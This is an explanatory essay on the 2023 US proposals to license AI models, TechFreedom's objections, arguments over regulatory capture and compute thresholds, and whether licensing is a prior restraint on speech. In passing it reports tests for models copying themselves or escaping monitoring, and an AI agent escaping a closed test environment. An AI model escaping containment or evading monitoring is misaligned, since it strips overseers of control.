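# Berin Szóka, TechFreedom and the 2023 proposals to license AI in the United States

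## The 2023 licensing proposals and TechFreedom's response

AI licensing requires a developer to get government permission, which the government can refuse or revoke, before building or releasing certain AI models. The US Congress received two licensing proposals in 2023. On May 16 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license powerful models. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page outline for a US AI law with licensing as its first item. Congress never enacted the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

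Opponents raised three main objections. The agency might come to serve the firms it regulates (regulatory capture). The cost of getting a license might protect established firms from new competitors. And because AI models produce text and images, requiring a license might be a prior restraint, meaning a government act that stops speech before it occurs.

Berin Szóka is president of TechFreedom, which calls itself a nonprofit, nonpartisan technology policy think tank. Much of its work consists of legal comments to federal agencies. It generally holds that regulators should hear the other side, count a technology's benefits as well as its harms, and use the laws they already have. Its staff have continued to work on AI since 2023. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, for example, Jung (2026) followed the federal government's effort to block Colorado's AI statute.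 The arguments about licensing that people might expect from Szóka mostly came from his colleagues or from allied groups.

### What Altman asked for

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Registration obliges a developer to tell the government about a model, while licensing lets the government refuse permission. Altman was clearer at the hearing itself. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether an agency should be able to take away a company's license and so put it out of business, and Altman said that it clearly should.

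Altman gave the fullest version of the proposal when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. He wanted Congress to set up an agency that would license every project above a given level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's computers. A model would have to pass these tests before release, and auditors independent of both the company and the agency would check whether it met the standards.

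It was less clear which models would need a license. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any statute would have to define what it covers. Altman answered that the easiest trigger would be a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Regulators would have to keep adjusting the threshold, lowering it as developers found more efficient algorithms. Altman preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate. When pressed for examples, he named a model that could help create novel biological agents and a model that could change people's behavior or beliefs through persuasion or manipulation.

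The persuasion test fits poorly with what Altman had told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, a little earlier. He said the license was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and not for what models could do at the time. Yet he had also told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. Read literally, a persuasion threshold might already have covered ChatGPT. Altman was improvising, and had offered to send Ossoff a considered list instead, but the reach of the whole proposal depended on a definition that nobody had written.

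Altman asked more than once that the rules spare smaller developers. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop start-ups, individual researchers or open-source projects. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said it might slow American industry while China moved faster, and might impose a burden that OpenAI could carry but a smaller firm could not. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He stopped short of asking for a full exemption, saying in the same answer that smaller developers would still have "to comply with things" because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

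He was also frank about how few companies the license would cover. Only a small number could afford to train frontier models, the most capable at any given time, and Altman told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that having fewer of them to watch had safety benefits as well as dangers. (Altman's enthusiasm did not last. The commentator Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, described his later "pivot" to "opposing all meaningful regulation".)

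The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham, Welch, Booker and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI that was skeptical of the plan, called licensing the centerpiece of Altman's testimony and reported that Blumenthal had described Altman as "night and day compared to other CEOs".

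The other witnesses disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, rather than a new agency. She conceded that some tools might need a license. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wanted an agency with powers over AI systems both before and after their release.

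Marcus also supplied the best-known argument against his own position when he added regulatory capture to Altman's list of perils. Under capture, he said, the government appears to act but nothing really changes, and the burden of compliance will "keep out the little players". Hawley, who would soon co-sponsor a licensing plan, said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Both men raised the objection before any think tank had answered Altman.

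### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Licensing is the first of five parts on the page that Senator Blumenthal's office published in September. The second would let people harmed by AI sue its makers, and would have Congress clarify that AI falls outside Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from most liability for content that others supply (the two senators had a separate bill on that point). The third would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. The fourth, on transparency, would require developers to disclose the limits and accuracy of their models, tell users when they are dealing with AI, and label deepfakes as AI-made, by watermark or other means. The fifth would give people notice and a right to human review when AI makes important decisions about them, and set strict limits on generative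 AI for children.

The licensing clause would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk situations. The senators gave GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as an example of the first category and facial recognition as an example of the second. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and would cooperate with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general. Its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators included expressly to limit capture, a concern Hawley had raised in May.

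The framework omits much of what a developer would want to know, including a number or test for "sophisticated", the grounds for refusing or revoking a license, and any exemption for small firms or open-source developers. It makes the license depend on having a testing program but has no provision for what happens if a model does badly. A firm with good procedures might well qualify even if its model's results were alarming. Altman had wanted models to pass specific tests.

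The framework also covered more companies than Altman's proposal, though it required less of each licensee. Altman had said that licensing was not for the models of 2023, but the senators named one of those models as their leading example. A facial recognition company far behind the frontier would need a license as well. The framework was a one-page outline and left some questions open. Blumenthal called it a blueprint, invited criticism from anyone, and hoped to have legislation by the end of the year.

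Microsoft endorsed it on September 12. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), the transcript of that day's hearing, records the company's president, Brad Smith, urging licenses for both advanced models and high-risk uses. He called a licensing regime "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but insufficient for every problem. He wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep approving drugs and learn to assess the AI in them, rather than have one agency take over everything. Microsoft had by then announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, so two business partners at the front of the market were both asking for licenses. This explains why critics looked for a commercial motive, though it doesn't make the companies wrong.

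Others at the hearing were less enthusiastic. Kennedy said that Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a coherent bill and expected baby steps. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, had the opposite worry, that procedural rules would do too little. He said that audits, assessments and certifications are necessary, but that companies turn them into box-checking and that they are no substitute for liability when AI systems harm people. His criticism applies to the licensing clause, though he did not single it out, because the clause mostly requires procedures.

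### The case for checking first

Supporters argued largely by analogy to systems that require a check before the public is exposed to risk. Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also governs how the owner builds it. Welch made the same comparison. Smith cited driver's licenses, and Marcus cited the FDA, which reviews drugs before patients can buy them.

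The analogies rest on a claim that some harms from AI can't be undone. The senators cited social media as a warning. Durbin recalled that Congress had given that industry room to grow when it was new and then disliked the result, and Blumenthal warned in September that AI would be even harder to contain once it was loose. Marcus argued that a company might try a product on a million people, or ten million, but that somebody outside the company should look at it before it reaches 100 million. He doubted that the lawsuits Hawley favored would be enough, because litigation can take a decade or more and existing law has gaps, for instance around mass-produced misinformation.

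The strength of this argument depends on the harm. It is very strong for a model that helps someone make a new pathogen, since damages paid later would repair little. It is weaker for a chatbot that behaves badly in conversation. Smith told Hawley that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife, the company fixed the problem the next day. Microsoft could do that because it ran the model on its own computers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The argument for a check before release is therefore especially strong for open-weight developers, whom Altman most wanted to spare.

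Supporters also pointed to the government's ignorance, since developers know far more about their models than officials do. Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data had gone into GPT-4. A license moves the burden of proof to the developer. In Marcus's version, the developer must make a "safety case" explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists must review it. Graham added that a company that can lose its license has a reason to be careful every day. Welch's reason was that Congress could never keep up with technology, and he cited the commissions that earlier Congresses had created for the railroads and Wall Street.

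But an agency has to be able to judge the safety case, and the supporters acknowledged that this would be difficult. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that without money and scientific expertise a new agency would be helpless, and that the companies would "run circles around" its staff. Marcus said that science still lacked some of the necessary tools, such as a reliable way to detect and label misinformation. The nuclear comparison seems weaker here, because in 2023 nobody could recognize a failing AI model as well as a reactor inspector can recognize a failing reactor.

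Another question was whether a US license would bind anyone abroad. Altman thought that the supply chain for advanced chips gave Washington leverage over who could build frontier models. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified in September that no nation and no company controls a chokepoint. Nvidia sells the chips, so it had an interest in that answer. Dally accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing, but he had doubts about controlling the models themselves.

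Blumenthal disagreed with colleagues who thought existing law was enough. He said the country has laws on airline and drug safety, and nobody concludes from this that medical devices need no rules of their own.

### What TechFreedom said, and who said it

By then, TechFreedom's staff had made nearly the opposite argument. On May 18, 2023, two days after Altman testified, four of them spoke at an open meeting of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency responsible for consumer protection and much of competition law. *Comments of TechFreedom at the FTC Open Commission Meeting* (Szóka, Jung and colleagues, 2023) contains the four sets of remarks, each under its speaker's name. None of the speakers mentioned licensing.

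Szóka's own remarks were about FTC procedure, not AI. He complained that the agency had replaced its policy statement on unfair competition without asking for public comment, and that it had ignored TechFreedom's request for a round of rebuttals on a proposed rule about non-compete agreements. He called an upcoming hearing on impersonation fraud "just another open-mic session" because it would give thirteen speakers five minutes each and allow no cross-examination. He asked why anyone should expect a real exchange on harder subjects if the FTC would not permit one on such an uncontroversial rule. The same question could apply to a future AI licensing agency, though Szóka did not make that connection.

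Andy Jung, then a legal fellow at TechFreedom, came closest to responding to the Senate hearing. He noted that several senators had proposed a new agency that week, citing Graham, Booker and Welch in a footnote. He called the idea that AI is unregulated a "myth", a word he borrowed from FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC can already bring cases against AI companies for deceptive claims and unfair practices, and it can write rules against specific practices of either kind.

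To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Jung wanted the agency to take the last requirement seriously because AI tools provide so many benefits. His approach largely relies on enforcing general law after a violation or harm has occurred, although the words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before anyone is hurt. It allows a company to sell a product until the government shows that the product does more harm than good, whereas Marcus's version of a license requires the company to make its case before selling.

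Santana Boulton, another legal fellow, responded to a different request. In March the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of GPT-4. Boulton objected that applying the precautionary principle to AI, which would mean holding the technology back until someone shows it to be safe, could sacrifice new drugs, better defenses against cyberattacks and gains for less skilled workers. She also warned that a crackdown could help America's rivals. These are fair objections to any license that delays a release, but they don't address the case that supporters cared about most, where a single release does irreversible damage.

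The fourth speaker, Bilal Sayyed, had directed the FTC's policy planning office, and he recalled concluding in 2019 that its staff lacked the expertise to advise the commission on AI in any depth. He believed that the agency as a whole still had very limited experience with AI, and he understood that it employed only ten people whom it called technologists. Both he and Jung recommended a standing advisory committee of outsiders. But if Sayyed was right, the agency would have trouble using the powers that Jung described. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had made a similar point at the Senate hearing when he called existing regulators under-resourced, and Montgomery, who was defending those regulators, agreed with him. The shortage also weakens the case for a new agency, which would have to find the same scarce experts.

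No direct reply from Szóka to Altman's testimony has come to light, although TechFreedom's podcasts and short posts from 2023 may contain one.

Allied groups did answer the hearing directly. In the same week, *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, from the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity, attacked the proposal by name. It argued that licensing would undermine innovation, raise compliance costs enough to hinder competition, and help China close the gap with the United States. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* made an argument closer to Jung's. The think tank said that the federal government, with 2.1 million civilian workers and over 430 departments, already had the capacity to deal with AI. The head count is a weak argument, because it doesn't show how many of those workers could test a frontier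 model. The charge of a "regulatory moat" was more serious, because it used Altman's own warning about burdens on small firms against his plan. None of the four TechFreedom speakers used that phrase on May 18.

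## Whether licensing would protect established AI companies

The charge that Altman wanted a "regulatory moat" combines the claim that OpenAI, Google and a few others would shape the rules to suit themselves with the claim that even neutral rules would burden small firms more. Either could be true without the other. An honest agency might still set requirements that start-ups couldn't afford, while an agency captured by the large companies might give everyone a cheap license and then supervise no one. The two problems also need different remedies. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework don't reduce the cost of compliance. Exempting small firms would spare them that cost but wouldn't change who writes the tests.

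### How incumbents could shape the rules

Established companies could capture a new licensing agency without bribing anyone. The agency would need tests for dangerous capabilities, and many of the people who know how to build such tests work for the companies whose models would be tested. The agency would therefore ask those companies for help, and their existing practices would become the standard. A rival with a different method would have to copy them or persuade the agency that its own method was as good. Officials would also have reason to favor applicants they know, because the public would blame them for a licensed model that caused a disaster, but hardly anyone would notice a useful model that was never released.

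The R Street Institute thought a single-industry regulator was especially prone to this, because neither the agency nor the industry wants new developments to disrupt it. Companies that help design the first rules also gain if those rules raise their rivals' costs. R Street gave no example of this.

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses use of the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he described how the commission's more than three million licenses had worked in practice. Besides preventing interference, broadcast licenses were originally meant to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but over the years the industry got those expectations weakened or removed. Because only license holders could compete, they grew rich, and they used the money to gain political power that protected them further.

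Wheeler ran the system, so his account deserves some weight. But two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same town, so spectrum licensing has to exclude some broadcasters. An AI license could go to every developer that passed the tests, and it would create similar quasi-monopolies only if few developers could afford to pass them. Wheeler called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" and wanted a new federal agency to enforce standards on all AI providers without licensing them. Companies would presumably try to capture that agency too, but they would gain less if it couldn't keep rivals out.

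The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went further in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), counting the lobbying for licenses as capture already under way. This stretches the term, since there was no regulator to capture. Their more useful point was that licensed companies could later dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't know what the models can do. They also worried about everyone relying on a few models. If many employers screen résumés with the same model, for instance, one bad judgment could lead all of them to reject an applicant.

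### How neutral rules could favor large firms

Many of the costs of a license are fixed. A developer needs lawyers, a testing program, an outside auditor and staff to report incidents, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A small firm has fewer sales to spread these costs over, so it has to charge more or earn less than a large one, and investors who foresee this may never fund it.

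Suppose that complying with a license costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 50% for a firm with $10 million, which would probably put the smaller firm out of business. The large firm might even benefit overall, because it would lose a competitor that could have forced it to cut prices.

An exemption for firms with revenue below $50 million would temporarily remove the small firm's disadvantage. But a firm that grew from $49 million to $51 million would suddenly face a cost of about 10% of its revenue, which might be its whole profit. Americans for Prosperity raised this problem in 2023, arguing that a promising start-up would have no incentive to grow past the cutoff. Phasing in the requirements would make the increase more gradual, though some of the testing may be hard to do in part.

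Revenue may be the wrong measure for frontier AI companies, since a new one can have very little revenue but a lot of investors' money. If its model costs $100 million to train, the hypothetical license adds 5%, and the training cost remains the main barrier to entry. Delay could matter more than the added cost, because an established company can keep selling last year's model while an agency studies its application, but a newcomer may have nothing to sell. R Street made a related objection to mandatory audits, arguing that developers update their systems so often, weekly or even daily, that many audits would be out of date before they were finished.

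Americans for Prosperity cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, as a warning, but cited no study of its effects. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018. A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 the overall effects had faded, although they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

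The GDPR applied to everyone, yet it favored the largest firms, at least for some months. It is weaker evidence about AI licensing, because it did not require companies to get permission before opening for business, and it took effect in a market with many small vendors, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. The effect on customers is the most likely to carry over, since a hospital that is unsure of its legal position may well choose a well-known AI supplier. But the size of the GDPR effect is a poor guide to the size of any AI effect, and the rebound suggests that part of the GDPR effect came from initial nervousness.

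### Open-weight models

TechFreedom's argument about competition largely concerns open-weight models. The think tank lists Reason's August 2024 article *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* among its own work, so the article can be taken as TechFreedom's position, though not as Szóka's personal one. The article criticized SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. SB 1047 was not a licensing bill, because developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model.

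The article's main objection was to the bill's liability rule, which would have made the original developer liable for harm from "derivatives" of its model, including copies that others had modified. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't control what strangers do with them, so the safest course would be to keep the model closed. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that this would hurt start-ups, many of which build on open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own. Exempting small firms wouldn't solve this problem, because an exempt start-up could still lose access to the models it builds on.

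Other parts of the article were less careful. It called the bill's term "critical harms" a vague catch-all, yet quoted the bill's definition, a list that included weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Only the last item, comparable harms to public safety, was open-ended. The article also left out the bill's cost thresholds. According to LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*, the sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, stressed that the bill would apply only to developers that spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million updating an existing one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that many small open-source developers could still meet the $10 million threshold.

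A license could be harder on open-weight developers than SB 1047 would have been. If it required developers to monitor their users and withdraw faulty models, open-weight developers could not comply, though OpenAI could with ChatGPT. An agency that wrote its conditions with ChatGPT in mind might therefore exclude open-weight models without mentioning them. Some officials might want that result, but they should at least choose it openly.

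Andy Jung proposed a different test in TechFreedom's 2025 comments on a federal AI Action Plan. He wanted agencies to look at marginal risk, meaning the risks and benefits that an open model adds compared with closed models or other technologies. This avoids blaming a model for information that anyone can find in a library. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten successive models could each add only a little risk, and the tenth might still be far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

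Wheeler and the two computer scientists also doubted that a government could enforce a license when capable models are free to download. Wheeler recalled a pirate radio station made up of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and expected pirate AI to follow. This is in tension with the moat argument, since a license that anyone can evade doesn't protect incumbents very well. Both arguments could be partly true if the license stopped law-abiding start-ups, whose investors and customers insist on compliance, but missed people who ignore the law. It would then reduce competition without adding much safety.

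### Whether a threshold would spare small firms

Supporters answer the point about cost by proposing to license only the largest models. A compute threshold suits this purpose because developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take. A small developer can therefore tell that it is exempt without paying for tests.

As training gets cheaper, a fixed licensing threshold covers fewer models of a given capability. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. In 2023 Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, was trained on 384 graphics chips for 60 days, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a threshold would help for a few years at most. Altman had proposed to keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would require smaller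 developers to get licenses.

Figures from Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies and a main competitor of OpenAI, show how quickly this can happen. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations, which President Biden's 2023 executive order used to decide which developers had to report to the government. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that set new performance records. A license triggered at 10^26 would have spared small firms, as promised, but also most of the models Anthropic released that year.

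The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a forum discussion, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quoted Kaplan's remark that many of the models had used "considerably less" and added that the count included the later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. If so, the threshold would have covered a few of the most important models. But to cover the rest, a regulator would have to lower it considerably, which might also bring in smaller companies.

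Other thresholds have their own problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. His evidence, as reported by Radar Digital, was that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A company could stay within a loss limit and still make its model more capable by doing more reinforcement learning.

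Kaplan preferred to combine several measures, including tests of what finished models can do and whether they can escape monitoring, with independent evaluators inside the companies. This is closer to the capability list that Altman favored in 2023, and it would probably identify dangerous models better. But a developer would have to run the tests to find out whether it was covered, so it would still face the fixed cost that the threshold was meant to remove. A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI would cover Anthropic and exempt start-ups, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model, which Altman had warned about. No threshold seems to exempt every small firm and still cover every dangerous model, so Congress would have to decide whether it would rather risk burdening small firms or missing dangerous models.

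### What Altman's later positions show about his motives

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is awkward for the simple claim that Altman wanted licensing to keep out competitors. If he did, one would expect OpenAI to welcome other rules that small firms would struggle to meet. The commentary *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* complained that OpenAI's four-page letter identified no specific provision that would do damage and proposed only to leave the matter to the federal government. Meta, Microsoft and Google also sent critical letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The thresholds in SB 1047 were aimed at companies like these, and they fought the bill as a burden on themselves.

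Altman testified before the Senate again in May 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, contrasted this testimony with the 2023 hearing. Altman now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" in the race with China, and he hardly mentioned AI safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies the AI industry likes, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

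Altman then moved back toward restraint. In June 2026 he and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. On November 30 he and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

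OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company in that position might sincerely want limits that bind its rivals too. A cap on capability would also be an odd way to protect a leading company, since it would stop the leader first and let others catch up. A cynic could still say that Altman likes regulation best when it is vague or far away. The record fits a company that dislikes rules that slow it down alone, whether its support for regulation is sincere or self-interested.

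The proposal could be right even if the motive for it were selfish, just as a company that sells smoke alarms can be right that houses need them. Motive matters more for the details, such as a test that only one company's methods can pass, because those are the hardest for outsiders to check.

In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that much of the case rests on a single day, September 12, when the heads of the other companies publicly endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman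 said that the work need not wait for one. The plaintiffs object to rivals setting the limits privately, which a license from Congress would avoid. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress for regulation.

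## Whether an AI license is a prior restraint on speech

Even a license that treated every company equally could be unconstitutional. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and US judges are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. The constitutional argument against AI licensing holds only if AI models or their answers are protected speech, a license would stop this speech in advance, and the government could not justify stopping it.

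### Why courts distrust permission to speak

*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) arose after a county prosecutor used a state nuisance law to shut down a Minneapolis newspaper that had accused officials of protecting gangsters. A judge barred its publishers from again producing a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" paper. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. The officials could still sue for libel, but only over something the paper had already printed. By then the public has read the article and can form its own view, whereas an order like Minnesota's keeps it from being published at all. The Court allowed rare exceptions, such as barring newspapers from printing troopships' sailing dates in wartime.

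Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film without submitting it to Maryland's censorship board, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It reasoned that a board whose job is to censor will be less sensitive to free speech than a court, and that a cinema owner facing a long appeal may give up. The state itself therefore had to go to court quickly and prove that the film was unprotected.

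In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio suburb let its mayor decide who could put newspaper racks on public property. He could refuse a permit just by declaring that a rack was not in the public interest. The Supreme Court allowed the newspaper to sue without first applying for a permit. A newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year has a reason to go easy on him, so he might never refuse anyone, and no court could review the articles the newspaper chose not to run. An AI company that needed the same agency's approval for each new model would have a similar reason to please it.

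In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who both work at organizations concerned with AI risk, apply these cases to AI. They accept that a model license would probably count as a prior restraint if the First Amendment protects AI at all, but they think it would be lawful if officials had clear standards, decided promptly, were subject to court review and bore the burden of justifying a refusal. Courts require less of permit systems that have nothing to do with content, such as those for large events in a park, but officials still need adequate standards.

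The licensing clause of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework has none of these safeguards, but Congress could easily add standards, deadlines and appeals. The burden of proof is harder to resolve, because a license is meant to put it on the developer and *Freedman* puts it on the government. Congress may have some room to depart from *Freedman* on this point. In a 1990 case about licenses for sexually oriented businesses in Dallas, the lead opinion did not put this burden on the city, partly because an applicant whose whole business depends on a license will go to court to get it. An AI company surely would too. But an AI agency would be reading a model's answers, whereas Dallas was not judging the content of films.

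### Whether AI answers are protected speech

*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026) gives TechFreedom's fullest case that AI licenses are prior restraints on speech. Corbin Barthold, the think tank's internet policy counsel, starts with the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The law violated the addressee's rights, whatever rights the foreign publisher had. Barthold infers that Americans have a right to read a chatbot's answers even if no human wrote them.

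Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the objection that this right covers only the information still available after the government has regulated its source. In that case, the Court refused to let Los Angeles hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would have stocked fewer books and the public would have had less to read. Refusing to license an AI system would likewise make information unavailable before anyone could ask for it.

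Barthold also argues that AI developers exercise protected editorial judgment when they choose training data, set a model's goals and decide what it should refuse. He compares them to social media companies, which a majority of the Supreme Court explained in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) exercise such judgment when they decide which posts to show. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google for the message, and Google changed the system. This shows that developers influence what their models express. But Google presumably never meant to depict Black Nazis, so the episode also shows that a model's output can be very different from anything its developer wanted to say.

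Szóka made a similar argument under his own name in July 2026, in response to a draft FTC policy statement that would treat secretly biased AI answers as a deception of consumers. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argued in *Comments of TechFreedom* that when an AI system answers a question, its developer is speaking. Some of that speech is commercial, such as a product recommendation that someone has secretly paid for, and the FTC may police it. Most of it is not commercial, and they argued that the agency should not check it for objectivity.

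The comments compare AI services with encyclopedias. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised accuracy and fairness without "bias of any kind", which is more than AI companies promise now. The FTC has sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices, but not over whether their articles were fair. The comments also cite the 2004 decision by the agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, not to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced", because doing so would have required evaluating the news itself. These comparisons work well for a chatbot's account of a political controversy but poorly for a model that writes a working cyberattack for a customer, because no encyclopedia or news channel does that.

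Neither document discusses licensing AI models. Barthold mentions prior restraint only in passing, once in a summary of First Amendment tests and once in arguing against a New York bill that would ban chatbots from giving professional advice. Szóka and colleagues wrote about penalties for content that a company has already produced. They did not extend their reasoning to a license refused for bias, but it would apply there too, since a government that may not punish an opinion can hardly forbid it in advance.

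Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a chatbot answers, no one with First Amendment rights is speaking. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He points out that GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers probably have nothing to say. He argues that training a model to be polite doesn't make its words the developer's, just as a mother who teaches her child to be kind isn't declaring her own love for Aunt Jennifer when the child says he loves her. In his view, the answers aren't the user's speech either, because people ask questions to hear something they haven't already thought of. He adds that the AI has no constitutional rights of its own, and that a company has only those of the people in it.

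This view leaves the public's interests in listening to AI and in using it to write, and Salib thinks both get weaker protection. His main authority on listening is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The government had refused to let a Belgian Marxist into the country to address American academics, and the Court upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason. He also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which upheld a rule against journalists choosing particular prisoners for face-to-face interviews.

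But judges usually defer to officials at borders and in prisons. *Lamont* concerned ordinary mail, and the reader won. Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. That was part of the problem, but the Court expressly relied on the addressee's rights. He also argues that immigration can't explain *Mandel*, because the Court had protected a foreign union organizer from deportation in 1945. That organizer lived in the United States, so he had speech rights of his own. The comparison shows that speakers get more protection than listeners in immigration cases, but not how much protection listeners get elsewhere.

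Salib wrote before the Court decided *Moody*, which strengthened the developer's side of the argument but didn't settle it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves an AI to decide which posts are hateful. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI text as an amplified form of the user's speech, and they advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. This seems prudent, since a law based on Salib's theory would probably be struck down if courts rejected the theory.

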